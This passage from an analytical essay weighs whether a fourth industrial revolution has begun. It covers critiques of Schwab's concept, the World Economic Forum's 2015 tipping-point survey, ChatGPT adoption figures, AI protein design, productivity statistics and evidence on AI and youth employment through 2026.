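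He found that all of them descend from the third revolution. AI research began in the 1950s with the first fast digital computers. That decade, Arthur Samuel wrote a program to play draughts, and in 1957 Frank Rosenblatt created the Perceptron, an artificial neural network that could learn patterns. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961, and by the 1980s engineers were combining robotics with machine learning so that robots could pick out parts from a random selection. The internet of things also has a precedent from the early 1980s, when staff at Carnegie Mellon University fitted switches to a vending machine to check its stock of drinks from their desks.

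The technologies do have the older origins Moll describes, but those origins don't support his conclusion. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of mines in 1712, about half a century before the first revolution began. The revolution came when better engines could drive a factory's machines. Moll himself notes that steel and electricity predated the second revolution, which depended on cheap steel and large-scale power generation. If old origins ruled out a fourth revolution, they would also rule out the second. The age of the Perceptron therefore doesn't settle whether neural networks have become revolutionary in use. Moll also finished revising the paper in April 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

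In *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2023), Ntsibane Ntlatlapa of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa objects instead that Moll examined technologies one at a time, when Schwab's claim concerns their fusion. Ntlatlapa agrees with Moll about the technologies he chose, but thinks Moll should have examined artificial organs, which join the physical and the biological, and technologies that help people understand or even influence brain activity. This is a fair criticism of the survey. Its most frequent answers were all digital, so Moll's case studies leave out most of the biology in Schwab's argument.

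Moll answers the point about fusion by arguing that technologies combine in every era, as spinning machines did with the steam engine. A robotic hand that responds to brain signals may be revolutionary for the person wearing it without transforming society. He also contrasts the "staggering confluence" of breakthroughs Schwab describes with Schwab's examples of the change in action, which include Uber, the Apple Watch, sensors in water pipes and a shirt that measures breathing. Ntlatlapa names more impressive combinations but gives no evidence that they have changed how most people work or live.

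### How to count revolutions

Schwab, Rifkin and Moll agree that digital technology is changing quickly and has large effects. They disagree about where one industrial revolution ends and the next begins, and other scholars divide the history differently. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies how new technologies spread through economies, counts five technological revolutions, beginning in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. Her fifth is the information age, so her count conflicts with Rifkin's as well as Schwab's. Moll objects to such schemes because they treat an industrial revolution as a burst of invention and investment, and so leave out slavery, class and empire.

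Perez and Murray Leach (2022) compared the schemes of economists, historians, neo-Marxists and management scholars, and concluded that they differ because each school studies different things and starts from different premises. That seems true of this dispute. Rifkin looks at infrastructure, Moll at work and class, and Schwab at combinations of inventions, so no discovery about the history of robots would make them agree on the number of revolutions.

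Philbeck and Davis largely concede this. They write that the concept is "not especially academic in nature", and they leave it to historians and anthropologists to divide the past into periods. They see the concept as a practical way to give people a common picture of confusing changes, so that they can act together while the norms, regulations and business models of the new era are still taking shape.

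This defence weakens Schwab's argument, because he did not present the fourth revolution as a convenient picture. He wrote that it was "unlike anything humankind has experienced before", and he used that claim to argue that leaders must rethink their institutions. His case for acting therefore depends on the change being unprecedented.

### Whose interests the label serves

Moll (2022), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology*, argues that the concept of a fourth industrial revolution is an ideology that serves the world's economic and political elites. By ideology he means a set of mostly unspoken beliefs that makes an existing order seem natural, so that even the people who lose by it consent to it. In his account, the free-market order of recent decades was in trouble after the 2008 financial crisis, and Schwab supplied it with the promise of a bright future. If people believe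 that technology drives social change, they are less likely to see poverty and unemployment as the results of political choices.

Moll also offers a mocking recipe for the message, in which a writer lists between 7 and 15 technologies, declares their convergence unprecedented, predicts that it will disrupt every part of life, and appeals to the earlier revolutions, naming a core technology or two for each. The recipe describes the opening of Schwab's book rather well, but a claim that follows a formula can still be true.

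Schwab's own wish for a "positive and common narrative" is better evidence. He hoped it would empower different communities and prevent a backlash, but he also wrote that nobody yet knew how the changes would unfold. If the narrative has to be positive before the effects are known, it leaves little room for people who conclude that they are losing from the changes.

Schwab called inequality the greatest societal concern of the revolution, so the charge goes too far if it means that he hid the fact that some people would lose out. Moll acknowledges that Schwab was also cautious about jobs in 2016, but thinks the Forum had dropped this caution by 2018, when it forecast 75 million lost jobs and 133 million new ones. Moll found in the methodological appendices that the forecast rested on what senior managers expected to happen in their own companies.

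Governments took up the label quickly. Narendra Modi made his 2018 promise about India at the launch of a Forum centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution there. In South Africa, President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a presidential commission on the subject in 2019. Moll quotes Alison Gillwald, a South African researcher on digital policy, who called the concept "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". She argued that the Forum's policy blueprints fill a vacuum in countries that have not publicly invested in deciding what future they want. The political analyst Nanjala Nyabola is harsher, and says that global elites use the story to deflect attention from what drives inequality (The Conversation, 2022).

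Gillwald's explanation is the more convincing of the two, because a ministry without a strategy will find a ready-made one attractive whoever wrote it. Even if elites benefit from the idea, it could still be true. Moll seems to recognise this, since he argues separately that no fourth revolution is happening.

Philbeck and Davis say the concept is meant to change behaviour as well as describe it, and they call their principles for using it "deliberately normative". They want technology to empower citizens rather than direct them. The World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution* page likewise presents the revolution as a chance to help people of all incomes and nations. Moll disagrees with Philbeck and Davis about who gets to decide. They name governments, industries and interest groups among those who should share the decisions. A worker who loses a job to a machine would probably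 need a union or a similar group to be heard, and by Moll's figures American unions represent half the share of workers they did in 1983.

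## What had happened by 2026: forecasts, adoption, productivity and jobs

Schwab made claims about output, work and the speed of change that people can check, so judging whether a fourth revolution has begun doesn't depend on definitions alone. The Forum had put dates on some of the expected changes before his essay appeared.

### The tipping-point survey

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum council on the future of software asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when 21 "tipping points" would arrive. Each was an event or threshold that the council took to mean a technology had reached mainstream society. Respondents chose a date range, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The council received 816 responses. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the average year in which respondents expected each event and the share who expected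 it within ten years. Schwab reprinted the shares in his book under the title "Tipping points expected to occur by 2025".

The share of respondents who expect an event can differ widely from the probability they give it. Suppose 79 people in a group of 100 think an event has a 55 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the other 21 put the chance at 40 percent. Then 79 percent of the group expect the event, but the group's average probability is only 52 percent. The survey's respondents also came from a single industry and presumably followed much the same news, so their 816 answers carry less weight than 816 independent opinions would.

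The average years have a different flaw, because the council left out everyone who answered "never". If half a group said 2020 and the other half said never, the average would be 2020. This probably explains why driverless cars and an AI board member have the same average year, 2026, although 78 percent of respondents expected the cars by 2025 and only 45 percent expected the board member by then.

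Four of the 21 items concern AI or robots directly:

| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45% | Yes, and on a loose reading since 2014 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | Unclear, because "performed" has no definition |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | No, far below 1% |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86% | Yes on a loose reading, since 2011 |

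The figure for driverless cars is 78.2 percent in the survey's results table but 79 percent in its entry on the subject, and Schwab's book repeats the 79.

Only the driverless-car item has a clear answer. Americans own roughly 280 million vehicles, so the threshold was about 28 million driverless ones. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had about 2,500 in late 2025, or one for every 110,000 vehicles in the country. In a few places they were already common. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that he saw more Waymos than ordinary cars on the road outside a San Francisco conference hall that October. The cars worked but had not spread widely, which counts against Schwab's claim that this revolution moves faster than earlier ones. A rise to several percent of American cars within a few years would help support the claim.

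The forecast about AI on a company board was already out of date when Schwab published it. In the same entry, he reports that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. This example isn't in the original survey report, and whoever added it to the book apparently did not notice that it undermined the forecast printed above it. VITAL helped to choose investments but was not legally a director, so a stricter reader might not count it. A stronger case came in October 2025, when Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote on its board.

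The forecast of a robotic pharmacist has the same weakness. A hospital pharmacy at the University of California, San Francisco had robots preparing patients' doses in 2011, four years before the survey, but no robot holds a pharmacist's licence. Accountants use software to search a client's records for unusual entries, but a human auditor remains responsible for the opinion, so whether AI "performs" such an audit depends on how one reads the word.

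Survey items that begin with "the first" are poor measures of a revolution because a single company can make them come true. Items about how widely a technology is used are better, but respondents were also too optimistic about some of these. For example, 79 percent expected nine in ten people to have regular internet access by 2025. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 74 percent of people were online that year, up from the 43 percent given in the survey report.

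None of the 21 items described general-purpose language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. This was not entirely the respondents' fault, because they could only date the events the council gave them. The council noted that software was getting better at learning, but its AI items were about machines doing existing jobs, such as driver, auditor and pharmacist.

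Schwab's book came closer than the survey. It repeats a forecast by Kristian Hammond, co-founder of a company that sold automatic writing software, that algorithms could generate 90 percent of news by the mid-2020s. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9 percent of new newspaper articles. Hammond was right that machines would be able to write the news, but he greatly overestimated how much newspapers would use them to do it.

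### ChatGPT and the speed of adoption

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best evidence for Schwab's velocity claim. Willison recorded Sam Altman telling developers in October 2025 that the service had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives 900 million for late February 2026. OpenAI had a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users.

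These figures are extraordinary, but they fit a straight line better than an exponential curve. OpenAI announced the 100 million in November 2023. It added about 30 million weekly users a month over the next 23 months, and about 34 million a month over the year after that. The number of users doubled about every eight months in the first period, but at the second period's percentage growth rate it would take about 20 months to double. In July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was still approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach that number. If the 1.2 billion also includes people who use only OpenAI's other products, ChatGPT's own growth slowed even more.

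Rifkin would probably answer that ChatGPT spread so fast because it was delivered over an internet that already existed. Someone who wanted to try it in 2023 already had a phone, a connection and the habit of typing questions into a box, whereas a family that wanted electric light in 1900 first needed a power line to the house. On this view, this rapid adoption is an achievement of the third revolution, whose communication network had become complete enough to deliver a new service to a billion people.

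The internet explains much of ChatGPT's growth, but not all of it, because thousands of other services had the same internet and hardly any grew like this. ChatGPT must also have been unusually useful. It is hard to tell how useful from the number of users, which counts a person who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses the system all day. Comin and Mestieri's distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively people use it also applies here.

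ChatGPT's growth therefore supports Schwab's claim about speed, but it does not show that the revolution is a new one. Rifkin's answer would be wrong if a technology that needed its own factories, vehicles or power supply spread almost as quickly. Household robots and driverless cars would both be fair tests. Driverless cars have so far spread much more slowly than ChatGPT, which supports Rifkin.

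### Protein design and the fusion of technologies

Schwab's other main reason for saying that a fourth revolution had begun was that digital, physical and biological technologies were merging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, seems to fit this argument well. It describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A protein that attaches to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug.

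凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from a Chinese news site, describes the laboratory work OpenAI did with the protein company Onava. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialised biology models then turned the designed shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. In a second experiment, the researchers tested new sequences for existing structures. For six nanobodies (small antibodies), the model redesigned the three loops that grip the target, and 128 of 182 versions worked. For fragments of five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 versions still attached to their targets.

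RFdiffusion, an AI system built for protein design, had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper. The comparison is rough because targets differ in difficulty, but a general model with specialised tools did not clearly beat RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature. A newer internal OpenAI model scored 43.7 percent against RFdiffusion's 27.8 percent, though laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that result.

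This is fusion in the ordinary sense, since a language model designed something that a laboratory then made and tested. But it fits Schwab's 2024 account, in which AI is the linchpin, better than his 2016 account of many technologies advancing together. The benchmark gain came from a better AI model and required no advance in biology. The subtitle of OpenAI's paper, "Beyond Specialized Models", also suggests one technology moving into a field that used to rely on others.

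One could decide between the two accounts by finding out what limits progress. If better AI models keep raising the success rate while laboratory methods stay the same, that supports the view that a single technology is spreading. If the rate stalls until laboratories can make and test proteins more cheaply, then rises as the models and laboratory methods improve each other, Schwab's original argument looks stronger. Rifkin could accept either result, because he already describes digitization as turning living things into information.

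### Productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is the hardest measure to reconcile with Schwab's account. His figures show it growing by 2.8 percent a year in the United States between 1947 and 1983, then slowing from 2.6 to 1.3 percent after 2007. Output per hour doubles in 27 years at 2.6 percent and in 54 years at 1.3 percent. He also reports that total-factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain, fell from 1.4 percent a year in 1995–2007 to 0.5 percent in 2007–2014. Economists often use this measure as a rough guide to technical progress.

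Schwab gives two explanations for the productivity slowdown. Official statistics miss much of the value of free digital services, and the gains of the third industrial revolution may be fading before companies have reorganised enough to benefit from the fourth.

Mismeasurement is real, but it would have to be very large to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at 2.6 percent after 2007, output per hour in 2014 would have been about 9 percent higher than it was. Across the whole American economy, which was worth about $17.5 trillion that year, that is some $1.6 trillion, or about $5,000 per resident. Free digital services would need to have supplied that much unrecorded value beyond what they already supplied in 2007, which seems unlikely.

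The explanation that productivity gains are delayed has better historical support. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got their largest gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around electric motors. If Schwab relies on this precedent, though, he weakens his claim that this revolution is moving much faster than earlier ones, because a faster revolution should also raise productivity sooner. It is also unclear how long the gains would have to be missing before the explanation should be rejected. *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021), a British working paper, quotes Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, as saying that the revolution "is just beginning", which is what Schwab had said in 2016.

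Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, holds the opposing view. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, the car, running water and the other great inventions of the century before 1970 transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Computers and the internet, he argued, produced a much smaller and shorter burst. In 2016 the IMF published a review of Schwab's book that draws this contrast and notes that American productivity growth has slowed since 1970, apart from a brief internet boom in the 1990s. The World Economic Forum knew of the objection early, having cited Gordon in *The biggest economic change the world has ever seen* (2015) a month before Schwab's essay came out.

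Some later writers took the revolution's existence for granted and saw slow productivity growth as a threat to it. WIPO's *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver as promised* (2022), written after almost two decades of such growth in most rich economies, warned that the slowdown might end the revolution before its benefits arrived. Gordon would say that slow growth is a reason to doubt that the revolution exists.

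Gordon also forecast that American labour productivity would grow by 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040. So far that looks too low. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth since late 2019 at 1.8 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. That is still below the average of 2.1 percent since 1947 and the 2.6 percent of 2000–2007, and the pandemic disrupted the recent figures.

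AI may account for part of the improvement. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, surveyed American workers in late 2024. Those who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 percent of their working hours. The economists estimated a productivity gain of 1.1 percent across the whole workforce, including people who didn't use it. Spread over the two years since ChatGPT's launch, that would be about half a percentage point a year. The estimate assumes that workers judged their savings correctly and spent the time saved on more work.

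In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found average time savings of about 3 percent and no significant effect on pay or recorded hours. Both studies describe people using chatbots and predate the agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 to take on "ongoing responsibilities", so the effect on output may since have grown.

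The productivity data still support Gordon more than Schwab, though less clearly than in 2016. Several years of productivity growth above 2.6 percent, across many industries, would be strong evidence against Gordon. If growth falls back towards 1.2 percent while most companies use AI every day, it will be hard to defend Schwab by saying that the gains are delayed. Rapid growth would not show whether Schwab or Rifkin is right, because Rifkin also expects large gains and would credit them to the third revolution.

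### Jobs

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation is probably the best-known number in Schwab's book. It is a narrower claim than a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, which is how people often read it. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation, based on nine features of the work, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They counted occupations with a probability above 70 percent as high risk.

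The number therefore describes what machines might become able to do, "perhaps over the next decade or two". It doesn't account for whether automation would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would permit it, or what new jobs might appear. It was also calculated for whole occupations, although most jobs mix tasks that a computer can do with others that it can't. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the tasks that individual workers reported to estimate that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

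American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025, so the popular reading of the 47 percent, that nearly half of jobs would disappear, has not come true so far. This growth doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's forecast, because their two decades run to about 2033 and the occupations they identified as at risk could shrink while others grow. Their ranking of occupations by risk has held up less well. They treated originality as a barrier to automation and found the highest risk in low-paid work, and Schwab accordingly expected "high-income cognitive and creative jobs" to grow. But language models turned out to be good at writing and programming, which many well-paid people do for a living.

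In 2026 researchers looked for AI's effects on young workers, who tend to get the routine parts of office work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada was more sceptical because hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

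The American and French results are consistent if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their current staff. Total headcount would then change slowly, and young people would be affected first. But companies also hire fewer junior staff when they are worried about the economy, and the Canadian result suggests that this is happening too.

This evidence modestly supports Schwab's warning that work would change before most people expected. It does not yet meet Moll's standard, which requires a change in what workers do all day and in relations between workers and owners. If the gap for young workers closes when hiring recovers, AI was probably not the main cause. If the gap persists and spreads to older workers, and employment in exposed occupations starts to fall, Moll will find it harder to argue that old trends are merely continuing.
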